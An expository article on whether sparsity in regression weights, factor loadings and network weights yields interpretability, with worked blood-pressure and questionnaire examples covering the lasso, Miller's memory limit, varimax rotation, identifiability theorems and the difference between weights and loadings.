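# Sparse models as explanations: what sparsity does and does not guarantee for interpretability

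## What a sparse model is and why it is read as an explanation

A sparse model is a statistical or machine-learning model in which most coefficients are zero. Analysts fit such models partly because they can predict better than models that use every available measurement, and partly because people can read them. Readability matters most in fields like medicine and criminal justice, where the person who acts on a prediction is usually a domain expert, such as a physician, who may have little training in statistics. Analysts hope that a physician can look at the few nonzero coefficients, see how the model works, and learn something about patients.

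An invented example shows the appeal. A clinic wants to predict systolic blood pressure from six input variables, that is, six measured quantities that go into the model: age, body mass index, salt intake, exercise, alcohol and resting heart rate. Suppose all six are on the same scale (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and none of them correlates with another. Linear regression gives each one a weight, the number by which the model multiplies it before adding everything up. An ordinary fit has six nonzero weights:

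blood pressure = 128 + 5.1 × age + 3.9 × body mass index + 1.1 × salt − 0.8 × exercise + 0.7 × alcohol + 0.4 × heart rate

A second version has two:

blood pressure = 128 + 5.1 × age + 3.9 × body mass index

If the first version is typically off by 10.0 millimetres of mercury, the second is off by about 10.1, because the squares of the four missing weights sum to only 2.5, which raises the squared error from 100 to 102.5.

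A physician can memorize the second version and apply it without a calculator. For a patient of average build who is one standard deviation older than average, it gives 133.1. She can also easily summarize it as "age and body mass are what matter for blood pressure", whereas nobody would try to summarize the first version in a sentence. But this summary is a claim about people's bodies, and her only basis for it is a short formula.

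### Counting nonzero entries

The simplest measure of sparsity is the L0 count ‖β‖₀, the number of nonzero entries in a list of weights β₁, …, βₚ. It is 6 in the first version above and 2 in the second. An analyst can look for the model with the smallest error among all those with at most k nonzero weights, but the search is hard because p input variables have 2ᵖ subsets. Six variables give 64 subsets, and thirty give more than a billion. According to Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the best exact methods for one family of sparse models can handle tens of input variables and thousands of samples within an hour.

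A common way round the search is to penalise the L1 norm, the sum of absolute weights, which is 12.0 for the first version and 9.0 for the second. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, built the best-known method on it. The lasso picks the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ is the outcome for person i (measured from its mean), xᵢⱼ is that person's value on input variable j, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against the squared error. Tibshirani wrote the penalty as an upper limit on the sum of absolute weights, which comes to the same thing.

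When the input variables are uncorrelated, the lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight and stops at zero, so weights no larger than that amount become exactly zero. In the clinic example, subtracting 1.1 leaves weights of 4.0 and 2.8 and sets the other four to zero. Ridge regression, an older method that penalizes squared weights, instead multiplies every weight by the same factor, so small weights shrink but don't vanish. When the input variables are correlated, the lasso still gives exact zeros because of the shape of its constraint. For two weights, the limit on |β₁| + |β₂| defines a diamond with corners on the axes, and the best point within it is often at a corner, where one weight is zero.

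The lasso shrinks the weights it keeps. The best two-variable model has weights of 5.1 and 3.9, while the lasso has 4.0 and 2.8. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) stresses that the L1 penalty is therefore not equivalent to the L0 count, and Rudin and colleagues add that the distortion gets worse as the model gets sparser. Even in the easiest possible case, a reader would be wrong to take 2.8 as the contribution of body mass index to blood pressure.

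The word "sparse" can refer to zeros in at least four places, including the weights of a regression, and a zero means something different in each.

| What is sparse | What one entry is | What a zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Regression weights | How much one input variable contributes to the prediction | The model never uses that variable |
| Factor loadings | How strongly a factor (an unobserved quantity inferred from input variables that vary together) shows up in one input variable | The factor has no direct part in that variable |
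| Network weights | The strength of one connection in a neural network | The connection is absent |
| Activations | The output of one unit in a neural network for one particular input | The unit is off for this input and may be on for the next |

Regression weights, loadings and network weights are fixed once the model is fitted. Activations change with the input, so a network with no zero weights can still have sparse activations. Rotating the axes can create or remove zeros among the loadings without changing how well the model fits the data.

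Sparsity can also be measured for a single decision. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a Sparse Explanation Value. In one version, it is the smallest number of input variables that must be reset to typical values to change the model's decision. For example, if the clinic calls in everyone with a predicted pressure above 135, it would call in a patient who is two standard deviations above average in age and one above in everything else, because the six-weight model predicts 143.5. Resetting age alone to the average lowers the prediction to 133.3, so the value for this decision is 1, even though none of the model's weights is zero. On real data sets, Sun and colleagues found low values in most common types of model, without any special training. A patient who only wants to know why the clinic called may therefore not need a sparse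 model.

### From short to understood

When Tibshirani introduced the lasso, the step from zeros to understanding took one word. The method tends to set some coefficients to exactly 0 "and hence gives interpretable models". Spelled out, the "hence" is an argument in four steps:

1. A model with few nonzero entries has a short description.
2. A person can hold a short description in mind.
3. Each remaining entry means something to an expert.
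4. So the expert understands the model and, through it, the domain.

In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) class sparse linear models as intrinsically interpretable, provided that people understand the input variables. Such a model has few enough coefficients for a person to follow, and each variable's contribution is exactly its weight times its value. The authors warn that the weight alone measures a variable's importance to the model only if the variables are uncorrelated and share a scale. The invented clinic was set up to meet both conditions, but a real clinic would not meet them.

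Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, treat sparsity as a form of "model-based interpretability", meaning that the analyst restricts the model beforehand so that it readily gives insight, rather than explaining a complicated model afterwards. If few enough parameters are nonzero, they write, a practitioner can take the corresponding variables as "meaningfully related to the outcome" and can read off the size and direction of each relationship. They attach two conditions to this. The practitioner should already have reason to think that a few signals drive the outcome, and nobody should interpret the parameters if small changes in the data change which ones are nonzero.

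The second condition is already a problem in the lasso's first worked example. Tibshirani used eight clinical measures from men awaiting prostate surgery to predict their level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood. The lasso kept three: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. He then refitted the model on 200 resampled versions of the data. The middle 90% of the refitted coefficients for prostate weight included zero.

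Rudin and colleagues make the broadest case for readable models. They object to training a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow, and then fitting a simpler model to explain it. They argue that the simpler model must be wrong about the black box somewhere, because otherwise it could replace the black box. They propose instead to constrain the model from the start in whatever way suits the domain, whether or not that means sparsity, so that people can read the model that makes the predictions.

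Rudin and colleagues dispute the usual objection that sparse models are less accurate. They argue that for tables of meaningful variables, many quite different models often have nearly the same error, and that when this collection, known as the Rashomon set, is large, it is likely to include a readable model. Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 variables, some of which people have mistyped, and by their account it is no more accurate than a decision tree with a couple of variables.

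This is a good argument for using sparse models instead of explained black boxes in high-stakes work, and the scoring sheets it favours are practical. One that Rudin and colleagues reprint screens for sleep apnea. It gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 from 40 upwards, and minus 6 for being female. Anyone who scores above 1 is sent for a test. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 25 scores 2 and is sent for a test; without hypertension, she would score −2 and would not be. The doctor knows exactly how the model reached each result, but the argument only secures knowledge of the model. The Rashomon set makes it harder to draw conclusions about the domain, because the readable model is then one of many that fit about equally well, and the others may use different variables.

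### What Miller measured

Step 2 is often justified by a numerical limit on how much people can handle at once. Rudin and colleagues defend sparsity partly by saying that people can handle only 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once, Sun and colleagues repeat the figure as a famous one, and both cite the psychologist George Miller. Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments on judgment and memory, but the participants in those experiments did not read anything like a model.

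In the judgment experiments, listeners heard a tone and had to identify it by a number. They never confused two or three different tones but often confused five or more, and at best they could sort pitches into about six classes. People could distinguish about five classes of loudness and about four of saltiness. Across all stimuli that varied in a single respect, the average was 6.5 categories, with a range from 3 to 15.

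In the memory experiments, people heard a list read at one item per second and then repeated it. They could recall about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable words. Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat this limit on memory as the same as the limit on judgment. He argued that the amount of information limits judgment, while memory holds a fixed number of "chunks", or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each contains. He suspected that the number seven recurred only by coincidence.

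Only the memory span is relevant to sparse models, and only loosely. Someone reading a regression usually has it on the page and has to multiply, add and compare, which Miller's listeners never did. It is also unclear what would count as a chunk, since "5.1 × age" could be one chunk or three (a name, a sign and a number). Training can also greatly increase how many items a person can repeat. Miller reports that the psychologist Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits until he could repeat about 40 in a row. Similarly, a cardiologist may see cholesterol, smoking and blood pressure as one familiar risk profile, while a student sees three separate facts. So even a firm limit on chunks would not set a limit on the number of input variables.

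Nelson Cowan later proposed a limit of about four chunks rather than seven, as *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* recounts, and the span varies with the material, from around eight for digits to one or two for shaded cubes. People recalled about three chunks when experimenters stopped them from rehearsing silently, according to work that *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews. These differences matter for a model with seven weights, though hardly for one with two, and Miller's paper gives no reason to draw the line at seven.

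### Four meanings of "interpretable"

People who build sparse models often concede that sparsity is a proxy for interpretability. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* counts it as only one aspect of interpretability. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019) calls it the typical proxy for linear models, but doubts that practitioners always find the resulting models more interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas that researchers had conflated. For sparse models, four meanings need separating: the model is short, a reader can predict its output, its parts have names an expert would recognise, and what it implies about the domain is true.

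A sparse model is short by definition if sparsity is measured by the number of nonzero weights rather than their proportion. A matrix of 100,000 weights that is 99% zeros still has 1,000 nonzero weights to read.

Predictability is close to what Lipton calls simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He grants that this fits the common preference for lasso models over dense ones, but denies that any family of models is inherently simulatable, since a large enough linear model is harder to follow than a compact neural network. The L0 count also doesn't measure how hard the arithmetic is. Rudin and colleagues compare point scores of 4, 4, 2, 2 and −6 with scores of 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8. Both lists have five nonzero entries, but only the first is easy to add up in a consultation. Whether readers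 can predict a given sparse model should be tested by forward simulation, in which a person sees the model and an input and must work out the output.

Names come from outside the count altogether, and a small trick with the clinic model proves it. Define a new input variable z as 5.1 × age + 3.9 × body mass index + 1.1 × salt, and so on through all six. The full model is now

blood pressure = 128 + 1 × z

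It has one nonzero weight, makes the same predictions as before, and is sparser than the two-variable version, but it is useless as an explanation because no physician has a word for z. Lipton argues that reading a model part by part requires inputs that are themselves interpretable, which rules out anonymous or heavily engineered ones. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Sparsity inside a network can fail to explain its predictions even when the inputs are ordinary words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, a 2021 study of text classifiers, forced the networks to concentrate their attention weights on a few positions, and found no plausible way to trace those positions back to a small set of influential input words.

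Truth about the domain is the property furthest from the definition of sparsity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, treats the size and sign of a linear weight as a direct indication of contribution. By arithmetic, this is correct for contribution to the prediction, but it is easily mistaken for contribution to the outcome. The clinic's two-variable model is short, a reader can predict its output, and both of its variables have names, yet it gives salt a weight of zero in a population where people who eat more salt have higher blood pressure. The sign of a weight can also mislead. Lipton notes that vaccination can be associated with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, so a penalty that drops those variables could reverse the sign.

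Murdoch and colleagues recount a hospital case in which a model with named parts had a false implication. Researchers modelled deaths among 14,199 pneumonia patients from 46 input variables, with a separate curve for each variable that a physician could inspect. According to the model, asthma lowered the risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the data had in fact died less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If the model had been used to decide whom to admit, it would have given those patients low priority. The researchers caught the error because they could read the asthma term and already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They used their knowledge of the domain to correct the model, which is the reverse of what step 4 describes.

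## Sparse factor loadings and what makes them unique

The researchers who caught the asthma error could do so because asthma was a recorded input variable whose meaning everyone knew. The factors in factor analysis are harder to interpret because nobody has measured them. The analyst assumes that a few factors produce the correlations among many input variables, and estimates the loadings from those correlations. An expert then usually names each factor by looking at which variables load heavily on it and which don't. Zeros are very helpful for this, but only if no other set of loadings, with zeros elsewhere or none at all, fits the data equally well.

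### The factor model and its free axes

For one person, the model is

x = Λf + e

Here x lists the person's values on the input variables, measured from their means. Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each variable and a column for each factor. The list f holds the person's factor scores, meaning their values on the factors, and e is noise that affects each variable separately. (Loadings lead from factors to variables. The weights for computing a factor score from the variables are different numbers.) If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of the input variables is

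Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ has the noise variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To get the covariance of two different variables, multiply their loadings on each factor and add up the products.

Now rotate the axes, which means replacing Λ by ΛQ for some matrix Q with QQᵀ = I. As Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, one line of algebra is enough to see the problem:

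(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

The covariance matrix and the fit stay the same, so the covariances never determine the loadings when there are two or more factors and Λ is unrestricted.

Suppose the invented clinic also gives its patients a questionnaire with six items, each scaled to variance 1. Three items ask about worry, tension and restlessness, and three about sadness, fatigue and loss of interest. The two tables below show loadings for the same answers. The dense loadings are the sparse ones rotated by 45 degrees.

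| Item | Sparse version, factor 1 | Sparse version, factor 2 | Dense version, factor 1 | Dense version, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Tension | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Restlessness | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Sadness | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Fatigue | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Loss of interest | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In the sparse version, worry and tension have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and worry and sadness have a covariance of 0. In the dense version, each factor contributes either 0.32 or −0.32 to the covariance of every pair. The two contributions add up to 0.64 for worry and tension, and they cancel for worry and sadness. The noise variance of every item is 0.36 in both versions.

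The sparse table suggests two separate traits, anxiety and low mood, and a patient can have either without the other. The dense table suggests one general trait, distress, which raises all six answers, plus a contrast that shows whether the distress is more low mood or more anxiety. These descriptions are equivalent for any given patient and differ only in their coordinates. Someone one unit above average in both anxiety and low mood is 1.41 units above average in distress and has a contrast of 0, and either description predicts a score 0.8 above average on every item. But a physician reading the sparse table would conclude that the questionnaire measures two conditions, while one reading the dense table would conclude that it measures a single condition that takes two forms. Collecting more covariances would not show which physician is right, and rotating the factors by any of the infinitely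 many angles other than 45 degrees would also give an equivalent description.

### Simple structure and the criteria that look for it

In the 1930s and 1940s, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that analysts choose among the rotations by counting zeros. He wanted each factor to be a "scientifically meaningful category", and he called a table of loadings with few nonzero entries in each row a "simple structure". According to *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2023), Charles Spearman and many others objected to rotation because the fit gives no reason to prefer one set of axes. Thurstone thought the idea plausible and complained of "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

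Thurstone gave five rules, which Rohe and Zeng (2020) reprint in an earlier version of their paper. Every variable should have a zero on at least one factor, and every factor should have several zeros. For any two factors, several variables should load on one and not on the other, and only a few should load on both. When there are four or more factors, many variables should load on neither. If the rules hold, a plot of one column of loadings against another shows two streaks of points running out from the origin, and the analyst can lay the axes along them. Thurstone did this by hand and eye, and he wrote that he never tried to interpret a result before looking at the plots. He warned that a plot whose points fill a circle evenly "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". He thought his rules were probably sufficient to make the structure unique, but he had no proof.

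Computers later took over the search. The most popular criterion, varimax, which Kaiser published in 1958, picks the rotation that maximises

V = Σₖ [ (1/J) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ( (1/J) Σⱼ λⱼₖ² )² ]

where λⱼₖ is the loading of variable j on factor k and J is the number of variables. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in one column, so V is large when each column mixes large loadings with loadings near zero. In the sparse version of the questionnaire, the squared loadings in a column are 0.64 three times and 0 three times. Their variance is 0.1024, and the two columns together give V = 0.205. In the dense version every squared loading is 0.32, so V = 0.

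Rohe and Zeng explain the preference for zeros with a single point (x₁, x₂) at distance 1 from the origin. Rotation moves the point around a circle, and the fourth powers add up to

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂²

Each point's contribution to the varimax criterion is largest when one of its two coordinates is zero. Varimax adds up these contributions, so the best axes run through the regions where the points are densest and farthest from the origin.

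Another family of criteria works more directly. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, minimise

Σⱼ Σₖ |λⱼₖ|ᵖ, with p greater than 0 and at most 1

and also allow the factors to correlate. At p = 1 this is the sum of absolute loadings, the same quantity that the lasso penalises in a regression. As p approaches 0, it approaches the number of nonzero loadings. All of these criteria pick the sparse version of the questionnaire over the dense one:

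| Criterion | Better when | Sparse version | Dense version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero loadings | Lower | 6 | 12 |
| Varimax | Higher | 0.205 | 0 |
| Lᵖ loss, p = 1 | Lower | 4.80 | 6.79 |
| Lᵖ loss, p = 0.5 | Lower | 5.37 | 9.03 |

Different values of p can give different loadings when some variables load on several factors. Liu and colleagues construct a case with seven variables and two factors in which four of the fourteen true loadings are zero. Minimising the loss with p = 0.5 recovers the true loadings, but p = 1 gives different loadings with fewer zeros. A smaller p also makes the minimum harder to find, so they advise starting with p = 1, which in their experience usually gives similar results to smaller values.

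With real data, rotation alone doesn't produce the zeros in a published table. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) points out that even if every variable truly loads on a single factor, the maximum likelihood estimates won't have that structure, because of sampling error. After rotation, the analyst has many small loadings and has to decide which of them to treat as zero. Rohe and Zeng note that the statistical software R prints a blank in place of any loading below a cutoff, so a table can look sparse because of a print setting. Liu and colleagues choose the cutoff by comparing how well the resulting models fit, with a penalty for every extra loading. They warn that a default cutoff is likely to remove too many loadings or too few.

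### What the theorems identify

A rotation criterion always returns a solution. Whether that solution is the true one depends on identifiability, which means that the distribution of the data and the model's assumptions leave only one solution, up to the order and signs of the factors. Several theorems address identifiability for different parts of the solution.

In 1956, Anderson and Rubin published a condition under which the covariances determine how much of each variable's variance comes from the factors (ΛΛᵀ) and how much is noise (Ψ). Whichever row of the loading table is deleted, the remaining rows must contain two separate square blocks of full rank, each with as many rows as there are factors. The questionnaire meets this condition. Without worry, for example, tension and sadness form one block, and restlessness and fatigue form another. The dense version also meets it, with the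 same blocks, because rotation doesn't change a block's rank. The condition therefore guarantees the split of 0.64 and 0.36 for each item but not the orientation of the axes. Sturma and colleagues explain that it yields the loadings themselves, up to the sign of each column, only if the analyst also fixes enough zeros, in a staircase pattern, to stop the axes from rotating.

Their own matching criterion starts from a complete pattern of zeros, which the analyst has to supply. It then asks whether the covariances determine the remaining loadings. For the questionnaire, suppose the analyst has decided that worry, tension and restlessness load on factor 1 alone. Their three covariances are the products λ₁λ₂, λ₁λ₃ and λ₂λ₃, and so

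λ₁² = (λ₁λ₂ × λ₁λ₃) / (λ₂λ₃) = (0.64 × 0.64) / 0.64 = 0.64

which makes the loading of worry either 0.8 or −0.8. The other two follow by division. In larger models the criterion looks for a variable and two separate groups of other variables that allow a similar calculation with determinants. It does this for one factor at a time and sets aside the factors it has already solved. When it succeeds for every factor, the covariances identify all the loadings up to the sign of each column, except for special combinations of values. A necessary condition is that every factor has at least three variables. If it had only two, and no other factor connected them, the analyst would see just one product, and 0.64 could be 0.8 × 0.8 or 0.9 × 0.71.

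Zeros alone do not guarantee uniqueness. Sturma and colleagues counted all 562 staircase patterns with at most seven variables and three factors, and only 174 of them identify the loadings. The matching criterion establishes identifiability for 172 of the 174, and Anderson and Rubin's condition does so for 150. An identifiable model stops being identifiable if extra zeros leave one of its factors with only two variables.

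Both of these results depend on zeros chosen beforehand. Rotation finds the zeros itself. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the Lᵖ rotation solution approaches the true loadings and the true factor correlations, provided that the true loadings uniquely minimize the Lᵖ loss among all solutions with the same fit. This condition holds whenever each variable truly loads on at most one factor, and it tends to hold when the true loading table has many zeros. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) gives minimal conditions for identifiability that don't involve any rotation criterion and also cover correlated factors.

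Rohe and Zeng instead use the distribution of the factor scores to locate the axes. If anxiety and low mood are independent and Gaussian (bell-curved), a plot of patients' scores on the two traits is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Anderson and Rubin had shown that a model with Gaussian factors contains no information about where the axes belong. But the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables with this rotational symmetry, by a theorem that goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. If the traits are independent and have heavier tails than the Gaussian, the patients far from the center are mostly extreme in one trait and ordinary in the other, so they form streaks that show where the axes are.

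The condition uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for any Gaussian variable. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax, applied to the principal components of the data, recovers the factor scores if people are independent draws from the same distribution, the factors are independent of each other, and each factor has a kurtosis above 3. The proof concerns large tables in which the numbers of rows and columns grow together. It covers the loadings only if they, too, behave like independent draws with a kurtosis above 3. In the sparse version of the questionnaire, a column with three loadings of 0.8 and three of 0 has a kurtosis of 1, so the result for loadings does not apply to it, even though its loadings have the simple structure Thurstone sought.

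Sparsity matters in this theory because it implies heavy tails. Any variable that is zero with probability above 5/6, but not always zero, has a kurtosis above 3. When Thurstone looked for streaks and zeros, he was therefore in effect roughly checking that the axes were identifiable, decades before anyone stated the condition. Rohe and Zeng present this as a reversal of nearly a century of statistical thinking, and they have a good case for large tables with clear streaks.

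The tails have to be quite heavy, though. In noiseless simulations, Pensky (2023), in *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, found that when the factors had a kurtosis of 9, the average error in the scores fell from 0.17 with 100 rows to 0.08 with 500. With a kurtosis of 3.25, it fell only from 0.34 to 0.30, and the error in the corresponding table for the columns rose from 0.32 to 0.42. The best criterion also depends on how the scores differ from a Gaussian distribution. In simulations of factor scores, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Discussion*, found that minimising the sum of absolute values gave smaller errors than varimax when half of the scores were exactly zero, and larger errors when the scores were heavy-tailed but not sparse.

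### When the truth is dense

The two versions of the questionnaire are a good test of these guarantees. Suppose general distress and the contrast really cause the answers, for example because one bodily process produces distress and a separate one determines its form. Then the true loadings are all ±0.57, and the sparse version is only a convenient pair of axes.

If the factor scores are Gaussian, every method that searches for sparse loadings returns the wrong ones. Varimax returns the sparse loadings because its criterion is 0.205 for them and 0 for the true loadings. Minimizing an Lᵖ loss gives the same result. Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because at p = 1 the true loadings have a loss of 6.79 and the sparse loadings, which fit equally well, have a loss of 4.80. Adding patients only brings the estimates closer to the wrong loadings. An analyst who fixes the six zeros in advance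 gets a model that fits perfectly, but the formula above still gives the wrong loadings, 0.8. The matching criterion correctly shows that these are the only loadings compatible with the six zeros, but no test of fit can show that the zeros themselves are wrong.

If distress and the contrast are independent and heavy-tailed, the truth does leave a trace. Say that each has a kurtosis of 9. Anxiety and low mood are then scaled sums and differences of the two, and adding independent variables brings them closer to the Gaussian, so each has a kurtosis of only 6. Varimax on the true factor scores would therefore pick distress and the contrast. Varimax on the loadings still picks anxiety and low mood. The same criterion gives two answers for the same patients, depending on whether the analyst applies it to the scores or to the loadings, and the right answer is the one with no zeros in the loading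 table. (Six noisy items would be too few to recover the scores this well. Rohe and Zeng's main example is a table of citations among 22,688 journals.)

The assumption that the factors are independent and heavy-tailed solves the analyst's problem here. But this is an assumption about patients, and it can be false too. Anything that makes patients extreme in both distress and the contrast at once, such as a recent bereavement, would break the independence.

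Economists have met the same difficulty. Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Can Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Factor Loadings?*, study the sparsest representation of a factor model and state in a footnote that the true model need not take this form. They also show how easily zeros appear, even when two factors have loadings between 1 and 2 on every variable, so that both factors affect every variable. If the first variable has loadings of 1.2 and 1.6, for instance, subtracting 0.75 times the second column from the first gives that variable a zero loading on factor 1. Subtracting about 1.33 times the first column from the second instead gives it a zero loading on factor 2. Both tables fit as well as the original if the factors may correlate, and neither zero reflects anything about the variable. Wei and Zhang conclude that it is generally impossible to recover the exact set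 of nonzero loadings, and they settle for an approximate set and a consistent estimate of roughly how many variables each factor affects.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) uses varimax and calls it particularly natural for tests of language models, because each question should probe only a few of the capabilities that the factors represent. That may well be true of a test that mixes translation with arithmetic, for example. But if the models differ mainly in a general ability that helps with every question, the true table has a dense column, and a rotation towards sparse loadings will tend to split that ability among several factors. The evaluators would then report separate capabilities for the same reason that the physician reported separate traits.

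If the world is sparse in the way the criterion assumes, sparsity therefore selects a single solution, and it is the right one. But sparsity can't show that this assumption holds. The theorems on rotation also take the number of factors as given, and that number can change how the factors are interpreted. In Rohe and Zeng's citation data, the journal *Annals of Probability* belongs to a mathematics factor with 10 factors and to a probability and statistics factor with 50. With 100 factors, probability and statistics separate. Rohe and Zeng find all three solutions meaningful and say that the best number depends on what the analyst wants to know.

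Even a unique solution does not include names for its factors. The physician gets the word "anxiety" from the wording of the three items and from what she knows about patients, not from the loadings of 0.8. Rohe and Zeng likewise named their journal factors from words in the journals' titles. When they analysed the abstracts of 144,136 papers that mention factor analysis, they extracted 50 factors. They read 7 as methods and 32 as subject areas, and set aside the other 11 as artefacts and anomalies, although the same algorithm had produced all 50. Only a test with other experts can show whether they would have chosen the same names.

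### The Interpretability Index

In October 2026, Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, proposed to measure the interpretability of a factor solution with a single number between 0 and 1:

I = √(ECV × GS)

ECV is the share of the input variables' total variance that the factors explain. GS is an average of the sparseness of the columns, in which factors that explain more variance count for more. With the settings that they recommend, the sparseness of one column λ is

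gs = (J^¼ − ‖λ‖₂ / ‖λ‖₄) / (J^¼ − 1)

where ‖λ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared loadings and ‖λ‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. A column with equal loadings throughout scores 0, and a column with a single nonzero loading scores 1.

In the sparse version of the questionnaire, a column has three loadings of 0.8 and three of 0. So ‖λ‖₂ = 1.386, ‖λ‖₄ = 1.053, and their ratio is 1.316. With J = 6, J^¼ is 1.565, and

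gs = (1.565 − 1.316) / (1.565 − 1) = 0.44

The factors explain 64% of the variance, so the whole index is √(0.64 × 0.44) = 0.53. In the dense version, every loading has the same size, the ratio is 1.565, and gs = 0 for both columns. The index is therefore 0, even though the factors still explain 64% of the variance.

A column reaches the maximum sparseness of 1 only if its factor affects a single variable, but Sturma and colleagues' result requires at least three variables per factor for the loadings to be identifiable. A factor that affects one variable cannot be distinguished from that variable's own noise. For the whole index to reach 1, the factors would also have to explain all of the variance, which takes as many factors as variables, each factor a copy of one variable. Such a solution would be very easy to read, but the reader would learn nothing from it beyond the list of variables.

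Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues applied the index to five well-known data sets, comparing the unrotated solution with ten rotations in each. Rotation doesn't change the explained variance, so within a data set the index ranks solutions by sparseness alone. On 24 mental tests taken by 301 people, varimax scored 0.440, and five rotations that allow correlated factors scored between 0.483 and 0.489. To break such near-ties, they counted violations of five checks modelled on Thurstone's rules, and they recommended the geomin rotation on that basis. On a personality questionnaire with 2,794 respondents, all ten rotations scored within 5% of the best score, and only the unrotated solution scored lower than that.

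The index is a useful measure of sparseness that works across methods, and it saves an analyst from comparing eleven tables of loadings by eye. But "interpretability" implies more than sparseness, and nobody in the study read a table of loadings, named a factor or predicted anything from one. The evidence that the chosen solutions make sense is that they agree with earlier published accounts of the data, such as the spatial, verbal, speed and memory factors in the mental tests.

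Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues also write that a high index together with few violations confirms that the structure "reflects real data properties rather than artifacts of a specific rotation criterion". The questionnaire is a counterexample, because its sparse version scores 0.53 and its dense version 0 whichever of them produced the answers. The index depends only on the loadings and the correlations between the factors. A physician might well find general distress, which has equal loadings on all six items, easier to explain than a factor that affects fatigue but not restlessness.

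## What zero and nonzero weights say about the domain

A physician can read from a table of loadings how anxiety shows up in patients' answers. To calculate one patient's score on the anxiety factor from that patient's answers, she needs weights instead. The weights and the loadings need not have zeros in the same places.

Take the sparse version of the questionnaire, in which worry, tension and restlessness load 0.8 on anxiety and the other three items load 0.8 on low mood. Now let the two factors correlate at 0.5, as they well might in real patients. The loadings keep their six zeros, but the linear estimate of anxiety with the smallest squared error is

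anxiety = 0.34 × (worry + tension + restlessness) + 0.03 × (sadness + fatigue + loss of interest)

Sadness has a loading of zero on anxiety but still gets a nonzero weight, because sad patients tend to have low mood and patients with low mood tend to be anxious. The last three weights would be zero only if the factors were uncorrelated.

The weights here are small enough to ignore, but confusing weights with loadings can do harm. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, contrast a surgeon with an engineer. The surgeon needs to know where the signal appears so that she can cut without damaging some brain function. The engineer is building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, and only needs to extract the signal accurately. Haufe and colleagues call a model with loadings a forward model,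 because it runs from the hidden signal to the measurements, and a model with weights a backward model. Regressions and classifiers are backward models. They warn that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights could cut the wrong region and miss the right one.

*Revealing the Joint Mechanisms in Traditional Data Linked With Big Data* (De Schipper and Van Deun, 2018) explains that sparse weights make the component score depend on a selection of the variables, which is useful for something like a genetic risk score, while loadings measure how strongly each variable is associated with the score. In the models that *A flexible framework for sparse simultaneous component based data integration* compares, variables with zero loadings had correlations close to zero with the component, but the weights had no such relation to the correlations.

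### Principal components with and without zeros

Many analysts never learn the distinction, because in the most popular method for summarising data it makes no difference. Principal component analysis replaces many input variables by a few components. Each component is a weighted sum of the variables, and the method chooses the sums that reproduce the data as closely as possible. Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, write the model as

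X = XWPᵀ + E

where X is the data table with one row per person. The weights W turn a person's data into component scores, the loadings P turn the scores back into approximate data, and E is the remainder.

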